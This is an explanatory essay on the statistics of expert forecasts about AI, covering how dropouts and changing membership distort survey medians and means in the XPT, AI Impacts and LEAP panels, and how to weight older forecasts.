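You can work out how much the people who left could have changed the median, even without knowing their answers. Suppose 100 people start and 81 finish. The full group's median is about the fiftieth answer, counting from the lowest. If all 19 leavers would have answered higher than everyone who stayed, that is the fiftieth stayer's answer, at about the 62nd percentile of the stayers. If they would all have answered lower, they fill the first 19 places, and the median is the thirty-first stayer's answer, at about the 38th percentile. The full group's median must lie between those two answers.

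In general, if a share m of the group is missing and m is below one half, the full median lies between these percentiles of the people who stayed:

lower limit = (0.5 − m) ÷ (1 − m), upper limit = 0.5 ÷ (1 − m)

| Share missing | Where the full median can lie among the stayers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44th to 56th percentile |
| 19% | 38th to 62nd percentile |
| 30% | 29th to 71st percentile |
| 40% | 17th to 83rd percentile |
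| More than 50% | anywhere |

Suppose 51 of 100 experts left. If they would all have given higher answers than the 49 who stayed, the median for the full group would fall among their unknown answers. So a reader who knows only that 51% of the experts left, and how the rest answered, can't put any limit on the full group's median.

Means are far more sensitive to dropouts. If 81 of 100 forecasters stay and their average is 1%, the mean for all 100 could be anywhere from 0.81%, if the 19 who left would all have said 0%, to 19.81%, if they would all have said 100%.

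A small change in percentile can mean a large change in the forecast, because forecasts of extinction range over several orders of magnitude. After the XPT, the Institute ran a survey that only some participants answered, and Hadshar gives the tournament medians for those who did. For the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. For the 21 AI experts who answered, it was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. The medians differ only because some people are missing, not because anyone changed a forecast. Only about 11% of the superforecasters were missing, so the full median can't be higher than about the 56th percentile of those who answered, yet it is more than two-thirds larger than their median.

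In the same comparison, including the people who skipped the survey raises the median in both groups, so they must have leaned towards higher estimates of the risk. They were only about ten superforecasters and eight experts, and skipping a survey isn't the same as leaving a tournament, but the result is a reason not to assume that people drop out at random.

### What the leavers' early answers add

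Suppose five of nine experts leave, and the four who stay finish at 1%, 1%, 3% and 5%, for a median of 2%. With more than half the group missing, the median for all nine could be anything from 0% to 100%. That range is much narrower if the five answered at least once before leaving.

Suppose the five leavers had first answered 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If none of them would have changed their minds, the nine answers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 10 and 20, with a median of 3%. That assumption may be too strong, so we could allow each leaver's answer to change by up to a factor of two in either direction, which you might justify by showing that no stayer's answer changed by more. The full median would be 2.5% if all the leavers halved their answers and 5% if they all doubled them. This narrows the range from "anything" to between 2.5% and 5%, which excludes the stayers' own median of 2%.

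The result depends heavily on how far the analyst assumes leavers might have moved, so the analyst should state that assumption and try others. A factor of two would be too small if something startling had happened after they left. The XPT suits this exercise because it collected private forecasts before any discussion began.

Where no early answers exist, organisers can ask the people who left. If 51 of 100 people have left and 10 of them reply to a one-question email, the share missing falls to 41%, and the full median must lie between the 15th and 85th percentiles of everyone who has answered. That range is still wide, but with 51 answers missing the median could have been anywhere. If the organisers pick the 10 at random and all of them reply, their answers also give a rough idea of what the other 41 think.

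Because of its experience with the XPT, the Institute chose to survey about 100 experts for a later study of nuclear risk, perhaps twice, rather than ask them to spend four months on a discussion platform.

### The people who never signed up

None of these limits cover people who never joined. About 500 people applied to the XPT after the Institute contacted laboratories, universities and think tanks and asked its professional contacts to spread the word. Research assistants then judged who was an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, and doesn't claim that it represents experts in general.

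Willingness to take part could have biased the two groups in opposite directions. Karger suggested that the experts most worried about extinction may have stayed away because they would rather work on preventing it. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real and would rather do crosswords or read. If both patterns were common, the XPT's experts were less worried than experts as a whole, its superforecasters were more worried than superforecasters as a whole, and the true gap between the two populations is wider than the one it measured.

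The experts may also have been biased in the opposite direction. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction from AI as a serious possibility. A commenter on the announcement argued that joining such a tournament was ordinary for a superforecaster but strange for an expert, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could cause extinction.

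Karger finds it reassuring that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys. But those surveys also depended on who was willing to answer, so they may share the bias. Some of them, like the AI Impacts surveys, start from a defined list of published researchers, so they have a response rate that shows how many people are missing. The XPT has no such list, so nobody can calculate its response rate.

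### A forecast frozen in October 2022

XPT participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The following year, Clancy used the forecasts to study whether faster science is worth the added danger, and his results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. In April 2026, a post on the expected value of working on AI safety still linked to the tournament's announcement. Unless writers give the date of the forecasts, readers will take the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% as current opinion. The Institute's newer panel, LEAP, surveys people repeatedly, but its results don't update the XPT's figures.

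By mid-2025, researchers could score some of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 resolved questions. Four were about AI's results on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

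| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. These results aren't independent, because someone who expected slow progress in 2022 would have given all four outcomes low probabilities for the same reason. A fair estimate of how strongly the evidence favours the experts is therefore much closer to the ratio for a single question than to the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying all four ratios together.

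The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' medians were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected more of new technology in general, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

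Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

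The people who did best on these questions didn't agree about extinction, so a reader can't use their accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each of the long-run risks. Karger had expected this, since participants who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI had made similar forecasts for the next few years, and questions on which people agree can't be used to tell which of them is right.

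The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

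## Separate changed minds from changed membership

A survey's average can change from one year to the next because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Suppose six forecasters give an event a 60% chance and four give it 20%, for a mean of 44%. Over the next year, three of the four doubters leave, and everyone who remains lowers their estimate by 5 percentage points. Six people now say 55% and one says 15%, so the mean rises to 49.3%. Anyone comparing only the two means would conclude that forecasters now thought the event more likely, even though everyone who answered both times had lowered their estimate.

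This is a composition effect, a change in an aggregate caused by a change in who is forecasting rather than by anyone changing their mind. In the example, it is twice as large as the real change in opinion and in the opposite direction.

### Splitting the change into parts

To separate the two effects, we need the original forecasts of the people who stayed. A year earlier, all ten forecasters averaged 44%, while the seven who stayed averaged 54.3%. The departure of the other three therefore raised the mean by 10.3 points. The seven then lowered their average to 49.3%, which reduced the mean by 5 points, for a net rise of 5.3 points.

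Newcomers add another part. If three people join and each says 70%, the mean for the new group of ten is 55.5%, which is 6.2 points above the stayers' mean. In general, the change in the mean is the sum of these differences:

- changed minds = stayers' new mean − stayers' old mean
- effect of leavers = stayers' old mean − everyone's old mean
- effect of entrants = everyone's new mean − stayers' new mean

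The effect of leavers also equals the share of the group that left times the gap between the stayers' old mean and the leavers' old mean. Here that is 0.3 × (54.3 − 20) = 10.3. A few departures from one end of the range can therefore distort the comparison more than the loss of half the panel would if that half had typical views.

Changes in membership can distort the median too. In the example, the median falls from 60% to 55%, which happens to be the right answer. But if four people had started at 60% and six at 20%, and five of those six had left, the median would have risen from 20% to 55% even though every remaining forecaster had lowered their estimate.

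Anyone who runs a repeated survey and can link each person's answers already has the four means this calculation needs. Few publish them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers draw up a new invitation list each time from people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, so researchers join or leave the list depending on whether they have published there recently. People often quote the results as a series, as if one group had kept changing its mind.

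The first attempt to follow the same people came in 2019, when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 to usable answers from 2016. They also surveyed a new sample of conference authors. The main question was when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

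Everyone who answered in 2016 gave a combined date of 2058, and the new sample in 2019 gave 2060. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of stable opinion. But the 49 people who answered twice moved from 2062 to 2076. The small overall change can be split up in the same way as the forecasters' mean:

| Step | Date moves | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 2016 respondents who weren't matched | 2058 to 2062 | +4 years |
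| Let the 49 change their minds | 2062 to 2076 | +14 years |
| Replace them with the new sample | 2076 to 2060 | −16 years |

This is a reason to doubt the stability, but it doesn't show that researchers as a whole had moved their forecasts by 14 years. With only 49 people, the shift was not statistically significant. The last step also changes both the people and the question. The new sample forecast when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is an easier milestone than the one in the 2016 question and should arrive sooner. If the new sample had answered the 2016 question, its date would probably have been later than 2060, and the two surveys would have looked less alike.

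Researchers with a first degree from Asia made up 29% of the people who ignored the 2019 invitation and 14% of those who replied. They tend to expect human-level AI much sooner than researchers with a first degree from North America, so the panel may have lost some of its most bullish members. That would fit the later starting date of the 49. The evidence is weak, however, because when Zhang and colleagues considered several personal characteristics together, none significantly predicted who replied.

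AI Impacts also included a matched panel in its 2022 survey. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them the same questions as before. But the widely quoted dates come from the main samples.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Same people as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, new sample | 524, of which 296 used | 20% | No |
| 2019, recontacted | 84, of which 49 matched | 24% | Yes |
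| 2022, main sample | 738 | 17% | Not as a group |
| 2023, main sample | 2,778 | 15% | Not as a group |

### What a 15% response rate allows

Because 85% of the people invited did not respond, the median for the whole list could in principle be anywhere, and we can only check indirectly whether the respondents are typical. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. They had also paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation, to reduce self-selection by people with strong views about AI's future. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. All this makes a large bias less likely, but it can't show that non-respondents would have given the same dates.

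A low response rate does less damage to a comparison between years than to a single year's estimate, because it creates a false trend only if the bias changes. If the response rate stays the same and the people who ignore the survey always expect AI ten years later than those who answer, both years' dates are too early by the same amount, and the difference between them is still right.

The largest movement in the series came between 2022 and 2023, when the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The organisers also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but the new venues don't explain the shift. Grace and colleagues report that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

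Question wording doesn't explain the shorter forecast either. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. In 2023 the first group put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the 2022 respondents expected 2040 and half expected 2080, for an average of 2060. For the average to fall to 2047 without anyone changing their mind, the 2040 group would have had to grow from 50% to about 83% of respondents. Some growth is plausible, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, which may have made enthusiasts keener to answer. The share of people who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. But a swing that large in fourteen months, with similar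 response rates, seems unlikely.

Most of the 13-year shift probably reflects a real change of opinion in the field. Some of it may come from younger researchers replacing older ones, and the main samples can't show how much. The shift was statistically significant, but that test only accounts for chance differences between samples, not differences in who was willing to answer. The data support saying that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the milestone 13 years sooner than researchers surveyed in 2022, but not that researchers brought their forecasts forward by 13 years.

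The method of combining answers can also create an apparent change. From the same 2016 survey answers, Grace and colleagues report a date of 2061 and Zhang and colleagues report 2058. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, whereas Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the medians of the curves' parameters. Anyone assembling a series from published reports should check that they all use the same method.

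### How LEAP follows its experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids much of this uncertainty because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute began in June 2025, sends a survey roughly every month, and plans to continue for at least three years. Each survey has five or six questions and takes an expert 30 to 40 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three surveys.

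The survey organizers sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. By the end of Wave 3, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 staff of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had also done so.

Unlike the Institute's 2022 tournament, LEAP has no teams and no debate, and panellists answer each survey once. LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, prorated by the surveys they complete, and awards prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

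Willingness to join still shaped the panel. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups and found that their main results didn't change. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the organisers record. If the economists who join are more excited about AI than those who refuse, giving more weight to the ones who joined doesn't remove that bias.

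The published response numbers are patchy and don't quite agree. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues say that expert completions fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and by another 4% to Wave 3, which would leave about 266 experts. But only 339 experts had completed any of the three surveys, so a fall to 277 in Wave 2 would be at most 18%. On either figure, most of the early loss came after the first survey, and most experts who returned for a second also returned for a third.

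The Forecasting Research Institute has since continued the panel, running Wave 4 in late 2025 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*) and Wave 9 in May and June 2026 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Neither summary gives the number of respondents, so they don't show whether the panel kept losing respondents.

### What changed between Wave 1 and Wave 8

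In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from Wave 1 for the first time. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is one of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

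Panellists gave a probability for each level. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives the expected level. A panellist who gives 20% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8, 20% to Level 9 and 10% to Level 10 has an expected level of 8.2. If they move 20 percentage points from Level 8 to Level 9, their expected level rises by 0.2.

A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both waves. These are the average expected levels for the people who did:

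| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so these changes can't have come from people joining or leaving. The experts' rise is equivalent to each of them moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, which is modest but not trivial for nine months. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest went from a technology of the decade in Wave 1 to a technology of the century by Wave 8.

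Individual answers moved more than the averages did, and in both directions. The Institute says that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The 74% can include people who changed their minds, because a point is five times the experts' average change. A panellist who went from 7.5 to 8.4, for example, would count among them. The other quarter of the panel moved by more than the distance between electricity and agriculture. Some of that movement must be real reconsideration, but some may be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering a hard question twice, nine months apart. The Institute could tell these apart by asking a few panellists the same question again after a week or two, when little has happened.

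### What a matched panel misses

A matched panel shows how views changed only among the people who stayed. At most 399 experts and superforecasters had completed any of the first three surveys, so the 264 are at least about two-thirds of those who answered Wave 1. If a third of the experts left, they would have had to lower their expected level by 0.40 on average to cancel the average rise of 0.20 among those who stayed. That would be surprising if they left because they were busy, but less so if they left because they had decided that AI was overhyped and no longer worth half an hour a month.

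In the full samples, the experts' estimate of the chance that AI will reach at least Level 9 rose from 32% in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8. The matched panel's estimate also rose, so the increase doesn't seem to depend on which experts are counted, though this is only a rough check. A better one would compare the Wave 1 answers of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed, although groups with similar first answers can still diverge later.

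Taking part in LEAP may also change panellists' views. They receive background information and past data with every survey, think about AI forecasts each month and can compare their answers with those of others. Experts outside the panel do less of this and may have changed their minds more slowly, or not at all. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same information also makes their forecasts less independent. The Institute could test whether taking part changes views by putting the repeated question to a sample of experts who have never taken a LEAP survey.

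### Following named individuals

The most direct way to avoid a composition effect is to track each forecaster separately. A chart published in April 2026 did this for well-known AGI forecasters, to show changes that an aggregate can hide. It included only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, using roughly similar definitions of AGI.

In 2023 and 2024, most of the people on the chart moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most changes were to later dates, including those by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

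The reversal is probably real, since it also appears in the AI Futures Project's own dated record, but the chart is too rough to measure its size. The author treated forecasts of a "superhuman coder" and of AI that can do 99% of remote work as roughly equivalent, and some people changed their definitions between forecasts, so an apparent change of mind could be a change in the milestone being forecast. The author also rounded every forecast to one of four dates (2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026), so the chart can't show whether someone changed their forecast and then changed it back between those dates. The uncertainty ranges are partly guesses.

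The chart includes the Metaculus community among the individuals, but the community is an aggregate whose members come and go. Its forecast can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind, which is the problem the chart was meant to avoid.

Counting only people who published at least two forecasts leaves out anyone who published one and then stopped. People who revise in public may change their minds unusually often, or may just enjoy forecasting. If ten people moved their forecasts earlier and thirty saw no reason to change theirs, it would be true that "everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier," even though most forecasters hadn't changed their dates.

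The author took the pattern as a reason to move their own date earlier too. That makes sense if the others had evidence the author lacked. But if they were all reacting to the same new models and test results, which the author had already taken into account, moving the date would count the same evidence twice.

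## Decide how much an old forecast is worth

Summaries of AI timelines usually mix forecasts of different ages, so their writers have to decide whether a number from 2024 should count as much as one from last month. Few explain their choice, although it can move the combined forecast by twenty percentage points. An old forecast may no longer match its author's view because the author has changed their mind, but it can also become inaccurate simply because time has passed.

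### Forecasts age even without news

The probability that an event will happen by a deadline should usually fall as time passes without it, and the drop can be large over a few years. At a constant 10% chance per year, an event has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of happening within five years. If it hasn't happened after two years, the chance that it will happen by the same deadline is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A table that still lists 41% overstates the forecaster's view by 14 percentage points.

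How far a forecast should fall depends on when its author expected the event:

chance now = (original chance by the deadline − original chance by today) ÷ (1 − original chance by today)

In the example, that is (0.41 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81, or 27%. Another forecaster might also have said 41% but thought the event impossible in the first two years. They should still be at 41%, because they didn't expect it to have happened yet. A third, who had put 30 of the 41 percentage points in the first two years, should be down to about 16%. To make the correction, you need to know the probability each forecaster gave to the event happening by today, which is a good reason to collect forecasts for several dates. If you have only one number, you have to guess the rest of the curve.

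The meaning of a forecast worded as "within ten years" depends on when it was made. Someone who said in 2022 that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving within ten years meant by 2032. If a summary in 2026 repeats the phrase without its date, readers will take it to mean by 2036, and the forecaster will seem to have become more sceptical. It's safer to convert such forecasts to calendar dates before using them.

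Adjusting an old forecast for the time that has passed doesn't account for news, and in AI the two can move a forecast in opposite directions. The adjustment lowers the forecast as its deadline approaches, while much of the news since 2022 has been of faster progress than forecasters expected. A sceptic's 20% forecast from December 2024 for a milestone by the end of 2030 would fall to about 14% by December 2026, assuming the chance is the same each year. If asked then, the sceptic might instead say 35% because of the news.

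### Updating and accuracy

The best evidence on how updating relates to accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. They focused on 515 people who worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts and who changed their own on at least ten questions.

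They measured three habits. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first but not repeats of the same number. Size is the average change between those forecasts. Confirmation is the share of all forecasts that repeat the previous number. Someone who says 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has a frequency of three, an average size of 28 points and a confirmation rate of one in four.

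To keep the comparison fair, they measured habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The table gives the Brier scores that their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in every other respect. These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are double those on the more common scale from 0 to 1.

| Habit | Well below average | Average | Well above average |
|---|---|---|---|
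| Frequency | 1.1 per question: 0.39 | 1.7 per question: 0.36 | 2.8 per question: 0.33 |
| Size of change | 10 points: 0.33 | 20 points: 0.36 | 31 points: 0.39 |
| Confirmation | 1% of forecasts: 0.35 | 19% of forecasts: 0.36 | 37% of forecasts: 0.37 |

"Well below" and "well above" mean one standard deviation from the average. The better forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. For comparison, about an hour of forecasting training lowered the predicted score from 0.36 to 0.34.

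Confirming forecasts had almost no correlation with accuracy on its own (0.04), and a relationship appeared only after Atanasov and colleagues allowed for the other habits. The study compared people who confirm often with people who confirm rarely, so it doesn't show that a reaffirmed forecast is a bad sign. Anyone summarising AI timelines has to compare confirmed forecasts with abandoned ones, which the study didn't do. In that comparison, a confirmed forecast has the advantage of showing when its author last held the view.

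People who made small changes were more accurate from their very first forecast, and presumably needed to change less. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at first, once the analysis allowed for the size of their changes, but were much more accurate by their last forecast. Their advantage came with the later forecasts, so a history of frequent updating is little reason to give an abandoned forecast extra weight.

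Frequent updaters seem to have done better by taking in news as well as by adjusting for the time left. Timing mattered for 92% of the questions, and on 73% it mattered and the event didn't happen, so anyone who kept lowering their forecast on those as the deadline approached would have gained accuracy. But frequent updaters also did better on the remaining questions, by a similar though less certain margin.

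### Whether updating causes accuracy

Atanasov and colleagues assigned the training at random, so they can say that it made people more accurate, but they didn't assign anyone to update more or less often. Trained forecasters updated about 15% more often than untrained ones, and their changes were about 12% smaller. In a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 17% of the benefit of training to the more frequent updates and 29% to the smaller changes. The uncertainty range for the frequency estimate runs from slightly below zero to 35%, so updating more often may have contributed nothing.

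Even the 29% rests on the assumption that nothing else both shrank people's changes and improved their scores. Better first forecasts would do both, and the training may have produced them by teaching people to start from historical base rates.

A simulation supports this more cautious reading. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each update had been 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making each update 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. Telling forecasters to make smaller updates would therefore have worsened their scores, even though the people who made small updates were the best in the tournament.

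Updating more often also seems to have diminishing returns. Superforecasters working in teams averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and among 175 of them the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant. Someone who revises an AI timeline every quarter may gain little by doing it every week. The paper also warns that its results may not hold in fields where large shifts are common, and AI may be one of them.

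*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with track records from the same tournaments, using 990 cases in which a forecaster took part in consecutive seasons. Accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.57 for making small changes and 0.52 for the number of forecasts per question. The accuracy measure also gives credit for answering more questions, so it may overstate how accurate the most active participants are.

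For individual forecasts, the same three correlations were only 0.13, 0.13 and 0.09. Readers of AI timelines are usually looking at a single forecast, and a person's habits are a very poor guide to whether a single forecast is right, though they are a fair guide to how that person will do over a season.

### Most forecasts are never revised

Tournament participants had reason to update their forecasts. They got feedback within months, and the most accurate appeared on public leaderboards. Most still made a forecast and didn't update it. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, counted the forecasts that 2,365 people made on 166 questions between 2011 and 2013. Questions stayed open for 106 days on average, but the median number of forecasts per person on a question was one, and the mean was 1.8. The most anyone made on a single question was 131.

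So forecasts go stale even in a well-run tournament with quick results. The organisers could discard most of the old forecasts and still have a crowd, because each question attracted almost 800 people on average, and about 13 or 14 new forecasts arrived each day. If a table lists only a dozen well-known AI forecasters, discarding the old numbers may leave three people who know each other.

### One set of forecasts, several answers

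Suppose four people have each estimated the probability that the same AI milestone will be reached by the same date. The first said 20% two years ago, the second said 30% eighteen months ago, the third said 60% two months ago, and the fourth said 70% one month ago.

The simplest method is to carry each person's last answer forward and give everyone equal weight, which makes the average 45%. Another is to keep only the most recent share of forecasts, such as the latest half, which averages 65%. Researchers have used cut-offs ranging from the latest 20% of forecasts to the latest 72%.

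Exponential decay is a compromise in which an old forecast still counts, but for less. Its weight halves each time a fixed period, the half-life, goes by:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of six months, the four weights are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.794 and 0.891. Multiplying each forecast by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the total weight gives about 61%. The two older forecasts make up half the group but have only 10% of the total weight.

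| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, last answers carried forward | 45% |
| Half-life of 24 months | 51% |
| Half-life of 12 months | 55% |
| Half-life of 6 months | 61% |
| Half-life of 3 months | 65% |
| Most recent half only | 65% |

You can't tell from the four forecasts which row is right, so a summary that uses decay should state its half-life and show the result with a different one.

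Old forecasts also need correcting for the time that has passed without the event happening. If the deadline is the end of 2030, today is the end of 2026, and each forecaster thought the chance was the same every year, this correction lowers the 20% to about 14% and the 30% to about 23%. With smaller corrections to the two recent forecasts, the equal-weight average falls from 45% to 41%. Giving older forecasts less weight, by contrast, raises the same average to about 60%. A writer who makes only one of these corrections can push the result in either direction, perhaps without noticing.

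You can also apply the weights to a median. You sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up their weights until you reach half the total. In this example, that happens at 60% with the six-month half-life. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a comparison of forecasters on Metaculus, describes the platform's Community Prediction as a recency-weighted median.

### Why old forecasts might deserve less weight

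The basic argument for favouring recent forecasts, given in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023), is that information builds up as an event approaches. A forecast of next Friday's share price should be better if made the day before than a month before. This is hard to dispute for a question that closes in three months, but it applies less strongly to a question about 2045, because two more years may bring plenty of news about AI and still leave most of the uncertainty.

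Exponential decay needs the further assumption that events invalidating earlier forecasts happen at a constant rate (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, *Kairosis*, 2024). The chance that a forecast is still valid then falls by the same proportion in every period. A half-life of six months implies about an 11% chance each month of news big enough to make all earlier forecasts obsolete.

Important news about AI arrives unevenly. Kokotajlo's probability of a TED-AI by the end of 2027 hardly changed between April and August 2026, then jumped in November. His April number still nearly matched his view four months later, but his August number was badly out of date after three. A half-life would have discounted the April number more.

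Hassoun and colleagues designed their method for this problem. It searches a sequence of forecasts for the point where their distribution last changed. For each possible point, it sorts the forecasts before and after it into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculates how likely the two patterns are if they come from different distributions. It then weights each forecast by the probability that the last change came before it.

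Suppose there is a 70% chance that the last break was in March, a 20% chance that it was in June and a 10% chance that it was in September. A forecast from February gets a weight of 0, one from April gets 0.7, one from July gets 0.9, and one from October gets 1. If no date stands out as a likely break, the weights stay close to ordinary exponential decay.

On a 2017 Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a probable break in early August. It gave forecasts made after the break weights of 0.8 or more, and earlier ones less than 0.25. Hassoun and colleagues found that the method predicted outcomes better than standard methods across 650 Metaculus questions. But it needs a lot of forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues assume roughly one break for every ten forecasts, and many public AI milestones don't attract ten dated forecasts in a year.

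### What happened on tournament data

In the Good Judgment data, exponential smoothing alone was less accurate than a model that Satopää and colleagues compared it with. In the model, the crowd has an underlying belief that drifts from day to day, and each new forecast is a noisy reading of that belief. The model corrects for over- or underconfidence at each level of self-reported expertise and can handle days when nobody forecasts. The smoothed average had a Brier score of 0.111 and the model 0.096, on the scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

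Part of that gap comes from the plain average staying too close to 50%, a common fault, rather than from how it handles time. A version of exponential smoothing that also learned to correct for this scored 0.102, which closes more than half of the gap. Anyone who finds that a sophisticated recency method beats a simple one should therefore check whether moving the simple method's forecasts further from 50% would have closed the difference.

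Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, combined forecasts from a set of 694,442 made by 9,480 people on 303 questions. His aggregate kept the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, weighted each forecaster by past accuracy and by how often they had updated on that question, and then pushed the result away from 50%. The least accurate forecaster got a tenth of the accuracy weight of the most accurate, and the least frequent updater got a tenth of the frequency weight of the most frequent. The aggregate multiplied the two weights, so a forecaster who ranked last on both would get one hundredth of the weight of one who ranked first on both.

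This aggregate was very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. If you picked one moment from a question that turned out yes and one from a question that turned out no, it would have given the first a higher probability about 98.5% of the time. Martin had expected more elaborate statistical models to beat it, but the best of them reached only 94%.

Martin had no equal-weight average for comparison, so we can't tell from the 98.5% how much came from recency and how much from the other adjustments. The measure also depends only on the order of the forecasts. A crowd could get a perfect score by giving 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't.

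The case for weighting by past accuracy is stronger. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and tried keeping only ten or twenty of them. Choosing forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season was among the selection rules that most clearly improved the combined forecast, although the median of all thirty was harder to beat than the mean.

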